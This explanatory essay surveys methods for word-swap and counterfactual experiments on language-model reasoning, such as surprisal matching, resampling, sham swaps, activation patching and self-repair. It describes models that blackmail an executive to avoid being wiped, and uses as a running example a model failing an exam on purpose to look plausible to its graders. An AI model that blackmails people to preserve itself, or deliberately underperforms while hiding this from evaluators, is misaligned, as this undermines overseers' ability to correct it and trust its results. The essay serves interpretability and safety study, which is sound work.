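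Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, thought this criticism too weak. They argued that nothing is ambiguous for a single trained model, because the input changed and the prediction changed with it. They objected instead that the result depends on things nobody meant to measure. Suppose a model has learned to judge the sentiment of single words from data that never included the mask symbol. When a word is masked, the model gives its prediction for the mask symbol. It can't have learned that prediction from data, so the prediction mostly reflects the random starting weights and the training settings.

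The same could be true of "look plausible to quickly". If nothing in the training data resembles the edited sentence, two equally good models might respond to it differently, and we would learn little about "watchers" from either response.

Hase and colleagues' remedy was to include texts with missing words in the training data. This made the models much more robust and reduced accuracy by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets. It is a poor remedy for coined words, though, because further training might change the vocabulary the researcher wants to study.

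### Measuring how odd an edit is

The usual measure of oddness is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives a word in its context:

s(word | context) = −log₂ p(word | context)

A word with a probability of 1 in 4 has a surprisal of 2 bits, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a surprisal of about 10 bits. Replacing the first with the second therefore raises the surprisal at that position by about 8 bits. If a word takes several tokens, its surprisal is the sum of theirs.

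In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) used this measure to compare ways of editing film-review sentences. They counted an edited sentence as outside the normal range if its surprisal exceeded that of 99% of the original sentences, so about 1% of unedited sentences would also count. They tested two versions of Google's small Gemma model, one fine-tuned on the task and one tuned to follow instructions. The ranges cover three ways of choosing which words to edit.

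| Edit | Outside the range, fine-tuned model | Outside the range, instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| "Unknown word" symbol | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |
| Mask symbol | 0.0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| Fluent replacement written by another model | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |

Placeholders were almost always abnormal for the instruction-tuned model and fluent replacements rarely were, but nothing was abnormal for the fine-tuned model. Whether an edit is odd therefore depends on the model, so researchers have to measure surprisal with the model under test. Relying on another model's probabilities, or on a person's sense of what sounds natural, may lead to a different conclusion.

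These edits were also much larger than a one-word swap. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's procedure starts by replacing a tenth of the tokens and can go up to half. If a single swap adds 8 bits to a 400-token passage, the average surprisal rises by only 0.02 bits per token. That would be too small to see in a score for the whole passage, so surprisal has to be measured at and around the swapped word.

The words after the edit matter as well, because an unlikely word can fit its sentence perfectly well and a likely one can wreck what follows. To measure this, the researcher takes the next few words of the original text and scores them twice, once after the original word and once after the replacement:

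E = Σ [s(next word | edited text) − s(next word | original text)]

The words whose surprisal is measured have to come from the original text. If the model generates its own continuation, it will mostly produce words to which it assigns high probability, so their surprisal will be low however odd the edit was. Oh and Schuler's correction for leading spaces also matters here.

E reflects changes in meaning as well as damage to the text. If the original text goes on to say "they could report me", "report" will be more surprising after "visitors" than after "watchers", because visitors are less likely to report anyone. Bad grammar tends to raise the surprisal of the next word or two, while a change of meaning can show up much later, so it helps to look at each word's surprisal before adding them up.

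### Coined words with no part of speech

Ungrammatical text is usually unlikely, but coined words can be an exception. In English, "overshadow" is a verb, and a bare verb can't be the object of "disclaim". But o3 writes phrases like "disclaim overshadow" often enough that the phrase may be quite likely for o3. The grammatical phrase "disclaim responsibility" may be less likely in the same place.

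The edited sentence also has a clear meaning, which the original may have lacked. A swap can mislead by repairing the sentence, and this is easy to overlook. If o3 then behaves differently, that may be because it now has an intelligible instruction to follow, in which case the researcher learns nothing about "overshadow".

No swap is clearly grammatical for such a word. "Concealment" would fit if "overshadow" works as a noun here, and "conceal" would fit if it works as a verb. If "disclaim" is a sort of label or exclamation, the phrase may have no grammar at all. Picking the right form is therefore as circular as picking a synonym.

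A partial solution is to use replacements that are as grammatically flexible as the original. "Eclipse", "cloud" and "mask" can all be nouns or verbs, and all are fairly close in meaning to "overshadow". The researcher can also test both "conceal" and "concealment". If they have the same effect, grammar is probably not responsible for it. If their effects differ, the form of the word matters, and any single swap is hard to interpret.

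Sorting the passages first will help more. In some passages, o3 uses "overshadows" as an ordinary verb with a subject and an object, so it is easy to substitute another word and keep the sentence grammatical. A string of odd words is the worst place to test any one of them.

### Inserted sentences in Thought Branches

The best evidence on unnatural edits to reasoning comes from *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025). In its main scenario, an AI assistant called Alex reads a company's emails and learns that the company will wipe it at 5pm and that the executive in charge of the wipe is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose him. The team collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four open reasoning models: two Qwen models, Nvidia's Nemotron Ultra and a version of DeepSeek's R1. They also studied a whistleblowing scenario.

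They then inserted sentences that might deter the model, such as ones that express doubt, raise an ethical concern or suggest an alternative. The sentences came from four sources:

- The researchers wrote some by hand.
- They took some from other models' chains of thought.
- They took some from the same model's chains, but from a different context.
- They had the model continue from the insertion point many times, and kept sentences that expressed the intended meaning.

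Sentences from the last source are on-policy, meaning that the model could plausibly have written them at that point. The others are off-policy.

The effects of the off-policy sentences on the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing clustered near zero. The resampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. Macar and colleagues inserted the sentences at the five most influential positions in each chain, but the pattern was similar at random positions.

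They also looked at the text just around each insertion, 128 characters on either side, and classified what the model did next:

| What the model did next | Sentence from other model | Handwritten sentence | Sentence from same model, other context | Resampled sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail: no effect | 26.1% | 24.5% | 27.6% | 11.4% |
| Blackmail: acknowledged | 9.7% | 10.7% | 10.3% | 21.1% |
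| Blackmail: plan shifted | 64.2% | 64.7% | 62.0% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing: no effect | 25.7% | 14.0% | 17.8% | 7.1% |
| Whistleblowing: acknowledged | 3.8% | 7.5% | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| Whistleblowing: plan shifted | 70.5% | 78.5% | 77.8% | 87.4% |

In the blackmail scenario, models ignored off-policy sentences more than twice as often as resampled ones. This can produce a false null, in which a researcher inserts a handwritten doubt, sees no change, and concludes that doubt plays no part in the decision.

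But the gap in plan shifts is small, 62–65% against 67.4%. Off-policy sentences usually changed what the model wrote next, yet the rate of blackmail barely changed. Some of these shifts must have faded before the model acted, perhaps because it recovered from the edit. A researcher who read only the next line or two would have greatly overestimated the effect of the off-policy sentences on blackmail.

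Resampled sentences may work better than off-policy ones partly because they are more relevant, and not only because they are more natural. For example, the off-policy insertion "But I'm not sure" could follow almost anything. The resampled insertion "However, that's speculative" came directly after the model generated text about whether the executive's lover might have his passcode. It is the more natural of the two, but it is also an objection to a specific plan.

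Resampling doesn't inflate every effect. When the team inserted sentences about self-preservation, such as statements that the model must survive, even the resampled ones had almost no effect on blackmail.

Macar and colleagues gave an AI agent access to token probabilities so that it could write more probable sentences, but these still had weaker effects than resampled ones. Screening replacements by surprisal will catch the worst edits but may miss others that don't fit the passage.

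The result is also weaker outside these two scenarios. In mathematics problems, resampled sentences had no local effect 32.3% of the time, the highest rate for any source, compared with only 9.2% for handwritten sentences. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. For example, "Check that sum again" makes sense in almost any calculation. The blackmail results seem the better guide for a test on a model deciding whether to fail an exam, but off-policy edits do not always have small effects.

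### The trouble with resampling, and what it can still do

Resampling avoids unnatural text, but it replaces a whole sentence and selects among candidate replacements. It therefore no longer isolates one word, which is what makes a word-substitution test useful.

Suppose the researcher removes "I should look plausible to watchers" and has the model write a new sentence, such as "I should just answer the questions properly." If the model then fails deliberately less often, the cause could be the missing mention of watchers, the missing wish to look plausible, or the new resolution to answer properly. The experiment shows that the thought mattered, but not whether the word "watchers" did.

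Selection makes this worse. Sentences that don't mention watchers may tend to be honest in other ways, so keeping only those also selects for honesty. Filtering is also harder for coined words. Macar and colleagues selected sentences using a standard numerical representation of meaning, which would treat "watchers" as having its everyday meaning and would not capture what o3 means by "illusions". Their measure of how persistently an idea returns after removal also selects on later text, so it may favour runs that were going in a different direction anyway.

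One answer is to keep the on-policy principle but apply it to a single token. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues had already developed a way to do this in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024). They had GPT-3.5 answer a question and recorded the most likely alternatives to each token. They then replaced the original token with each sufficiently likely alternative, discarded everything after it, and had the model continue many times. Comparing the resulting answers shows how much depended on that token. They used only words that the model might well have chosen because, as they point out, almost any story would change if someone forced the word "coconut" into it.

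Substituting a word the model might have written itself has a big advantage over an ordinary swap because it doesn't introduce unnatural text. What a language model writes next depends only on the text so far and on chance. If the model would have written "graders" in 8% of runs, then a passage edited to say "graders" is identical to the passage in those runs, provided the tokens also match.

Still, a natural swap can change the outcome for reasons that have little to do with meaning. Across seven tasks, Bigelow and colleagues found tokens that sharply changed the final answer, and some of them were punctuation marks or spaces. In one question about an actress, the model favoured the correct answer, Robin Tunney, until the 34th token, when it switched almost completely to Mia Sara. The choice between "that" and "who" could matter too. If punctuation in the same passage moves the outcome by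 10 points, a 10-point effect for "watchers" is weak evidence that the word's meaning is responsible.

The bigger limitation is that the likely substitutes mostly share the suspected meaning, so they can't provide the contrast that the test needs. For example, a model that has just described its graders might write "watchers", "graders" or "them", but is unlikely to write "visitors". The researcher can look for passages where the model gave similar probabilities to, say, "watchers" and "users". The context in such passages also doesn't make the word obvious. But there may be few of them, and they may differ from passages where the model strongly favored one word.

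Sentence resampling can also serve as a first stage. If removing the whole thought in a natural way changes nothing, there is little reason to test the words in it. If it changes a lot, the researcher can have the model rewrite the sentence many times and keep only versions that differ from the original in the tested word. Perhaps one version in several hundred will qualify, but sentences are short, so generating them takes little compute.

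### Illegible reasoning: useful or damaged?

Deleting strange text raises the same difficulty as replacing it. Jozdien raised this problem in the discussion of o3's spandrels and published the promised paper, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, in 2025 under the name Jose. Jose ran R1, one of the paper's main examples, three times on each of 100 GPQA questions, without the multiple-choice options, and had GPT-4o score the chains for illegibility. The average score was 4.3, and 29.4% of the chains scored 7 or higher. Some were gibberish, with fragments of several languages run together.

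Jose argued that models get some use out of such reasoning. A natural way to test this is to keep only the legible parts of a chain and have the model answer from those. Suppose accuracy falls from 60% to 30%. The drop could have at least three causes. The cut removed whatever information was in the illegible parts. It also shortened the chain, which leaves the model fewer positions to compute in. And it joined pieces of text that were never next to each other, which the model may handle badly. The drop alone therefore doesn't show that the illegible parts had a meaning that people can't read.

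Different controls would separate these possibilities. Cutting the same amount of legible text from the same chains would show how much damage a cut does in general, though it would also remove useful content. Another control would replace the illegible parts with filler of equal length. If accuracy recovered, the model had needed the extra positions rather than the words. Length does seem to matter. One reader had QwQ, another open reasoning model, answer from complete chains. It gave more correct answers from chains that were more illegible, but the effect disappeared after controlling for length.

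A more basic problem emerged later, when nostalgebraist reran the R1 experiment in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026). The rerun used Jose's code and changed only the hosting provider, the company that runs the model on its servers, from Targon to Novita.

| | Targon (Jose's data) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Chains scoring 7 or higher | 20.3% | 0% |
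| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The 20.3% comes from a recount of Jose's shared files. The recount didn't reproduce the paper's 29.4%, but both figures are far above zero. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, both providers ran R1 in the same compressed format, so compression doesn't explain the gap. On the questions where the original chains had averaged 7 or more, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. A faulty copy of the model would be unlikely to do better, so the fault is probably in Targon's set-up, and much of R1's apparent private language was probably a malfunction.

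Jose replied that the rerun was "pretty convincing", agreed that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims, and regretted not having first tested the model's abilities with different providers. Jose also reported feedback that the grader had given bad scores to some reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes similar trouble with reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and relying on a language model to judge it.

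Jose still maintained that illegible reasoning might help a model reach the right answer, even if legible reasoning would have helped more. nostalgebraist agreed, since the rerun had only compared illegible reasoning with legible reasoning. nostalgebraist suspected that Targon's gibberish was also no better than no reasoning at all, but had not tested this. In Jose's own resampling experiment, with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, legibility had very little overall correlation with correctness, though it seemed to help on some questions and hurt on others.

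The rerun doesn't cast doubt on o3's vocabulary, which OpenAI and Apollo observed without an outside host. nostalgebraist considers the two cases quite different because o3 begins in an odd but readable style and gets stranger, while a badly served R1 lapses into unrelated words. But in a word-substitution test on an open model, a passage generated on a faulty server is off-distribution for the working model even before any word is swapped. The researcher should run the model on a standard benchmark with two providers, or on their own machine, and check that the scores agree before collecting passages.

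### The same problem inside the network

Activation patching is similar to the word-substitution test, but it edits a language model's internal state instead of its input text. Researchers copy part of the state from the model's run on one input into its run on another and see whether the output changes. If it does, they infer that this part of the state carries the relevant information. Like a word substitution, the edit can create a situation that never normally arises.

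Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give a tiny example. A network stores its input x, a number, in three units as (x, 0, x). Its output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third, so the output is always x. Only the third unit contributes to this output. The first unit also holds x, but it is multiplied by 0. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero.

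Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in information from a run on 3, along a direction that mixes the first two units equally. The first unit differs by 2 between the runs and the second doesn't differ, but patching along this direction adds 1 to each. The state goes from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, as if the input had been 3. The researcher would conclude that the first two units carry the input to the output, but the patch itself activated a pathway that is normally inactive.

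Makelov and colleagues found what looks like the same thing in GPT-2 Small. The model had to supply the last name in a sentence. For example, if Mary and John go to a store and John gives some milk to someone, the right name is "Mary". Patching one learned direction in a certain layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. Patching the entire layer, which includes that direction, increased the preference by 8%.

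*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) disputes whether this should be called an "illusion". It argues that good explanations can meet the definition, and that the practical cases come from the way Makelov's team trained and evaluated their patches. Makelov and colleagues concede that, in the toy network, a different choice of axes would swap the illusory direction and the faithful one. They think real networks are different, because there the new axes would have to mix separate components.

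*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on the word. It proves that, to a first approximation, patching a whole state changes the output by the sum of the changes that its perpendicular parts would produce separately. One part can exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way. In the GPT-2 case, the rest of the layer would contribute about −55%. The paper also shows that methods trained to produce the largest possible effect will find such parts. When the same method was trained to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. A large effect may therefore come from how the researcher searched for it, which is a good reason not to try many replacement words and keep the one that changes behaviour most.

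Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that unnatural internal states are common, and that three popular methods of intervention produce them. They give a simple geometric reason. Suppose all of a model's normal states lie inside a circle of radius r. If we combine the horizontal position of a point on the right edge with the vertical position of a point on the top edge, both values are normal, but the new point is r√2 from the centre, outside the circle. Something similar happens when a researcher puts a normal word into a normal sentence where it doesn't fit.

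Some of these unnatural states are harmless because later parts of the network don't respond to the difference, but others are not. In one of Grant and colleagues' small worked examples, a patch turns a "B" into an "A" as intended, but in one of two cases it does so through a unit that is never active for a real A. When they move the patched state back among the normal ones, the effect disappears.

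The damage can also stay hidden until the context changes. In an extension of the example, the patched network still answers A when a separate context value is below 0.75. When that value is between 0.75 and 1, it answers C, which the unpatched network never does in that range. A word swap that looks harmless in one passage could likewise do damage in another, so researchers should test it in several contexts before treating it as safe.

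A word swap changes only the text, and the network computes its own internal state from the result. A researcher therefore can't activate a dormant pathway by mixing two directions at will, as they might by overwriting that state directly. But strange text can still lead to strange states, and a researcher can't tell from the final answer whether the model used its usual pathway to reach it.

### The sham swap

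Medical researchers give some patients a sham treatment that has everything but the active ingredient. The equivalent here is a sham swap, an edit that disturbs the text as much as the real swap but leaves the tested meaning in place. The result of the real swap then splits into two parts:

p(real) − p(original) = [p(real) − p(sham)] + [p(sham) − p(original)]

The first bracket estimates the effect of the meaning, and the second estimates the effect of the disturbance. Suppose the model fails on purpose 60% of the time with the original text, 45% with the real swap and 52% with the sham. Of the 15-point drop, 8 points come from the disturbance and 7 from the meaning. With 400 continuations of each version, the 95% interval for the effect of the meaning is about 0 to 14 points, so a firm answer requires several sham swaps and more continuations.

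A control edit should keep the sentence's meaning while adding about as much surprisal as the test edit. Suppose the test edit changes "watchers" to "visitors" in the sentence "I should look plausible to watchers and finish early", and that this adds 8 bits of surprisal. The researcher can leave "watchers" alone and change "finish" to another word with the same sense that also adds about 8 bits. This doesn't require a guess about what "watchers" means, so it suits words whose meaning is unclear, such as "illusions". Alternatively, the researcher can replace "watchers" with a rare synonym, such as "invigilators", if it adds about as much surprisal. This disturbs the text in exactly the same place as the test edit. If the two controls give different results, the synonym has probably brought in associations of its own, or the guess about the meaning was wrong.

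The match should use E to cover the following words as well as the replacement, and it should also cover the number of tokens. Even then it won't be perfect. "Invigilators" and "bananas" might be equally unlikely after "look plausible to", but "invigilators" is a rare word that fits, while "bananas" is a common word that makes no sense. The experiment with the probability-reading agent suggests that this difference affects models.

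Human judgement can catch some of what surprisal misses. The researcher can show people the real and sham versions, unlabelled and in random order, and ask how grammatical each one is and whether it makes sense. The two should get similar ratings. For coined words, people should also rate the original, because what matters is how much the edit changes the rating. A swap that turns nonsense into good English needs a sham that does the same, for instance by fixing another odd phrase nearby. Where the ratings and the model's probabilities disagree, the probabilities are the better guide to what is normal for the model, and the ratings are useful mainly as a warning.

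Replacements drawn from the model's own predictions need fewer controls, since the model might have written them anyway. They are the best choice when they provide a real contrast. A sham edit using another likely token in the same sentence is still worth running, because Bigelow and colleagues found that a choice as trivial as a comma can have a large effect.

A further technique makes small disturbances easier to see. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, separate a model's calculations from the chance involved in picking words. At each step, the model gives every possible token a score, the program adds a random number to each score, and the token with the highest total wins:

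next token = argmax [score(token) + noise(token)]

One way to sample a model's next token is to add a random number to each candidate token's score and choose the highest total. If the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, this reproduces the model's normal probabilities exactly. A researcher can then continue the original and the edited text with the same random numbers. If the edit hardly affects the scores, the two continuations will be identical for many tokens, so the point where they first differ is a sensitive sign of disturbance. If the replacement has a different number of tokens, the researcher must align the random numbers starting from the first word after the edit.

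Ravfogel and colleagues used this to examine interventions on GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 8B, and found that interventions meant to be narrow had wide side effects. For instance, edits aimed at gender altered completions unrelated to gender. In a word-substitution test, the researcher would compare where the real and sham continuations first depart from the original. If the sham continuation departs much later, the sham edit has disturbed the model less than the real swap, even if both added 8 bits. The change in meaning may cause part of that gap, so the comparison works best between candidate shams, to discard those that barely disturb the model.

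## Running the model on: how it detects, ignores or repairs a swap

Even a well-matched replacement can hide a word's effect, because the model may correct the edit as it continues writing. Suppose a model is reasoning about an exam, and a researcher changes "I should look plausible to watchers" to "I should look plausible to visitors". The model continues, "Visitors? I mean the people checking my answers," and then fails the exam on purpose as often as before. The researcher finds that the swap had no effect, even though the model failed because it thought it was being checked.

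This is written repair, in which the model puts the missing meaning back into its text. Internal repair happens earlier. While the model is still computing its next token, some parts of the network make up for a signal that the edit weakened.

Redundant context is different from both. If an earlier sentence already mentions the graders, the information was never lost, and the model can carry on exactly as it would have without the edit. In repair, the edit changes what the model does. Repair and redundant context often occur together, because the surrounding text is the obvious place for a model to find the missing meaning.

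### How a network makes up for a missing part

A language model computes each token in one pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and a block of neurons called an MLP, which processes the information at a single position. The attention heads and the MLP add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns this total into a score for each possible next token.

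Researchers often study a part of a model by ablating it, which means replacing its output with zeros or with its output on some unrelated text. The score of the correct token often falls by less than the ablated part had been adding to it, which means that the outputs of other parts have changed too.

The best-known case is the sentence about Mary, John and the milk, which GPT-2 Small has to finish with "Mary". Certain "name mover" heads copy the name to the end of the sentence. When researchers ablate them, "backup" heads in later layers start copying it instead. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, suggest how this could work:

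1. Early parts of the network add a signal to the residual stream that a name is needed.
2. The name movers respond to the signal, copy "Mary" and probably cancel the signal.
3. The backup heads could do the same job, but by the time they run there is no signal left, so they do little.
4. With the name movers gone, nothing cancels the signal, and the backup heads respond to it.

In support, they fed the backup heads the internal state that the name movers normally receive, and the backup heads began copying names. They call the general idea speculative and note that some basic kinds of head don't seem to have backups.

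Backup heads are hard to find by removing one part at a time. GPT-2 Small has eight documented ones. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked heads by how much ablating each one mattered and scored how well the ranking picked out those eight, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ranking scored 0.60 in the intact network and 0.94 after the three main name movers were removed.

Larger models compensate too. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the ablated contribution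 explained 92% of the variance in the compensation.

McGrath's team trained this model without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected as the cause. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the network performs better if other parts can do the same job.

Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several families of models on ordinary training text. In their worked example, a head adds 0.5 to the score of the right token, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, so the network has repaired the other 0.3. Repair was usually partial and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it overshot, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

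Some of this repair is just arithmetic. Before computing the final scores, the network divides the residual stream by a number S that reflects its size. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the new divisor S′ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more:

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score − (S/S′) × head's contribution

This assumes that the ablated head's new contribution is about zero. If the original score is 10, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, then the score changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. The rescaling offsets more than a third of the loss, even though no other part of the model compensates. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as a rough guide.

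Another mechanism is called anti-erasure. Suppose one part of the model adds 1 to a score, and a later part responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the first part also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3.

Newer work suggests that this may explain much of what looks like repair. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, had four models judge statements true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the preference for the right verdict. Instead of simply removing that signal, they adjusted it in steps, from full strength through zero to fully reversed, and measured how much various later parts contributed at each step. The results roughly followed a straight line:

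contribution = a + g × strength of the signal

Here a and g are constants for each part. Of the 81 parts that the signal could reach, 68 had a g reliably different from zero, and 52 of those had a negative g. These 52 are counterweights, which push against the signal in the normal network and push less when it weakens, without needing to detect any damage. The high share of counterweights is partly due to how the team chose which parts to study. The straight line holds only within the signal's normal range.

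Correction also seems to be a normal part of how many models work. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to partly reverse what the previous layer added, even without ablation. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, although researchers first found backup heads in it, so layer-by-layer correction can't fully explain repair.

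### From missing parts to changed words

A word swap changes the text but leaves the network intact, whereas ablation damages the network while the text stays the same. If a researcher changes "Mary" to "Anna", the name-mover heads still work and will copy "Anna", so the backup heads have no failure to compensate for. The ablation findings therefore apply only partly to word swaps. The right-hand column below is inferred from how the mechanisms work.

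| Finding from ablation | Does it apply to a word swap? |
|---|---|
| Backup heads take over | Mostly not, because the main heads still work and respond to the new word |
| Rescaling boosts what remains | Probably only a little, because the new word adds a signal of its own |
| Counterweights push less | Probably, if the swap weakens the signal they oppose |
| Removing one thing at a time understates its importance | Yes |

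If the parts of the model that counteract a swap respond in proportion to it, they will shrink its effect without removing it, and running more continuations will help detect what remains. It is more serious if the model switches to another source of information, because that can remove the effect entirely.

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied changes to the text itself, which they call "related but distinct" from ablation. They tested five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on prompts in which they had deleted words, replaced words, scrambled the letters within words or added irrelevant sentences. They also trained small models on error-free number sequences, and these too could often continue a sequence correctly after some of its numbers had been changed.

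To trace the effect of a change, they restored the internal state at one position to its value for the original text. In the first layer of a ten-layer model, restoring a changed position affected the right answer's score about 20 times as much as restoring an unchanged one. A few layers later, restoring the unchanged positions had more effect. The larger models showed the same shift at varying depths. So the influence of a changed word soon spreads to the rest of the text, and correcting only the word's own position in a later layer will do little.

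Garg and Beck chose changes that left the right answer the same, and counted a model as having recovered if its output was right. Some of these recoveries may be cases of redundant context, so the result doesn't show that the network rebuilds the missing word.

### Editing one number in a sum

*Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that an edit can change how a model uses its own reasoning. The researchers had gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of gpt-oss-120b, add pairs of three-digit numbers in steps. For 111 + 435, the chain of thought runs "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546". They made 256 chains that were identical except for the numbers.

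They then changed one number and recorded the next result. If the second "511" becomes "611", for instance, a model that uses the edited number will write 641, and one that doesn't will probably write 541. Averaged over the steps they tested, the model followed the edit 39.3% of the time. Even at one step where it only had to copy the finished sum, it copied the edited number only about half the time.

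A researcher might conclude that the written steps were mostly for show. But the number 511 appears twice, once as the result of one step and again at the start of the next, and the result depends on which copy is edited:

| Number edited | Next result follows the edit |
|---|---|
| First 511 only | 9.4% |
| Second 511 only | 21.1% |
| Both | 100% |

When the copies agree, the model relies on them completely. When they disagree, it usually gets the original result from somewhere else. Ordinary overdetermination doesn't fully explain this, because editing the second copy together with the earlier sums that led to it raised the rate only to 58.8%. Kang and colleagues think the model was often working backwards from the right answer to the original question.

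To find out when this happens, Kang and colleagues left the text unchanged and inserted the edited number's internal state at one layer at a time. The model mostly followed the edit when it was inserted between layers 5 and 19, and mostly gave the original result when it was inserted earlier or later. Late edits presumably do little because the model has already used the number by then. It is more surprising that early edits fail. Kang and colleagues suggest that the early layers check the number for consistency, so an early edit gives the model time to use other sources.

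They tested this idea by controlling the model's attention pattern, the set of weights that determines how much each position draws on each earlier one. They edited the second 511, or its equivalent in the other sums, under three conditions:

| Attention pattern | Next result follows the edit |
|---|---|
| The model's own, free to change | 21.1% |
| Taken from unedited runs | 73.3% |
| Taken from edited runs | 14.7% |

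The last condition is the control. Forcing a pattern on a model is a large disturbance, which might by itself make the model follow the edit. Both sets of patterns therefore came from 20 other addition problems, so they were equally foreign to the sum being tested. The only systematic difference was whether those 20 runs contained an edit. If the disturbance had caused the increase, patterns from edited runs should also have raised the rate, but they lowered it slightly.

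The model therefore seems to shift its attention away from a number that doesn't fit. The plain edit produced a false null at this step because it changed the process it was supposed to measure. In normal runs, the model relies on the number far more than 21.1% suggests.

The step in the table is one of the most pronounced cases, and results at other steps were less consistent. Patterns from unedited runs generally made the model follow edits more often. At the first addition, though, patterns from edited runs made the model write nearly random numbers. At the copying step, both sets of patterns made it follow the edit less often than it did with neither.

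It is also unclear how the model marks a number as suspect. Earlier researchers had linked a direction in the model's internal state to backtracking. When Kang and colleagues subtracted that direction at the edited number, the model followed the edit 56.6% of the time, up from 21.1%, while subtracting random directions had no meaningful effect. This suggests something like doubt, but the average difference between edited and unedited states barely pointed in that direction, and Kang and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

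The biggest limitation is the task, because a model can often add three-digit numbers without writing anything down, so it can still reach the right answer when a written step is wrong. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, edited single steps in three small models' reasoning on maths, general knowledge and logic. Each model tended to ignore the edited step on tasks that were easy for it and to follow the error on hard ones. Kang and colleagues expect some repair on hard problems too, because each step of a hard problem can be easy.

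Unlike 611, which is an incorrect sum, "visitors" can only be wrong by clashing with the rest of the passage. A model should therefore repair it more often when the passage also mentions graders, and less often when "watchers" was the only hint of them. The two copies of 511 suggest another reason to replace every mention of a word at once. If one "watchers" becomes "visitors" and another stays, the mismatch itself may cause the model to look for other evidence.

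### What the model writes after an edit

Kang and colleagues also let the model finish its reasoning after each edit. They sorted the continuations into four kinds, labelling 60 by hand and all 3,072 with another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The last column gives invented examples of each kind for a swap from "watchers" to "visitors".

| Kind | By hand | By model | After a word swap |
|---|---|---|---|
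| Correction: points out the error and fixes it | 73.3% | 66.6% | "Visitors? I mean the graders." |
| Follow Through: carries the error to the end | 3.3% | 11.7% | Plans for visitors and answers honestly |
| Recovery: adds a step that makes the error harmless | 10.0% | 15.7% | "That is, visitors who will mark this." |
| Override: reasons with the error, then gives the right answer anyway | 13.3% | 6.0% | Plans for visitors, then fails on purpose |

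The 60 hand-labelled continuations came from only five addition problems, so the larger sample is probably the better guide to the rates.

Kang and colleagues read Correction and Follow Through as signs that the model uses its written steps, and Recovery and Override as signs that it already had an answer and was justifying it. Their reading of Correction is doubtful, because the model could produce the same text whether it detected the error by checking the step or because the step didn't lead to an answer it already had.

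In three of the four kinds, the model ends with the right answer. The final answer was unchanged in 88% of cases by the model's labels, or 97% by the hand labels, but in most of those cases the model had dealt with the edited number before answering. Someone who scored only final answers would miss this and could easily conclude that the number had no role. Kang and colleagues make this criticism of a well-known 2023 method from Tamera Lanham and others at Anthropic, which inserts mistakes into a chain and counts how often the final answer stays the same.

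A model can also reach the same answer whether it ignores an edit or recovers from it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes two ways to tell these cases apart after inserting an error. One is to end the reasoning right after the error, so the model can't fix it in writing. The other is to hide the question, so the model has to answer using only the reasoning that contains the error.

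Both can be adapted for word swaps. If the swap changes the outcome when the reasoning ends at once, but not when the model keeps writing, the model is probably repairing the swap in its written reasoning. If the swap changes nothing in either case, the model may have repaired it internally, the context may have supplied the same information, or the word may not have affected the outcome in the first place. Hiding the question is riskier in the exam example, because the instructions also contain the model's reason to fail.

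### Seven ways to disturb a chain of thought

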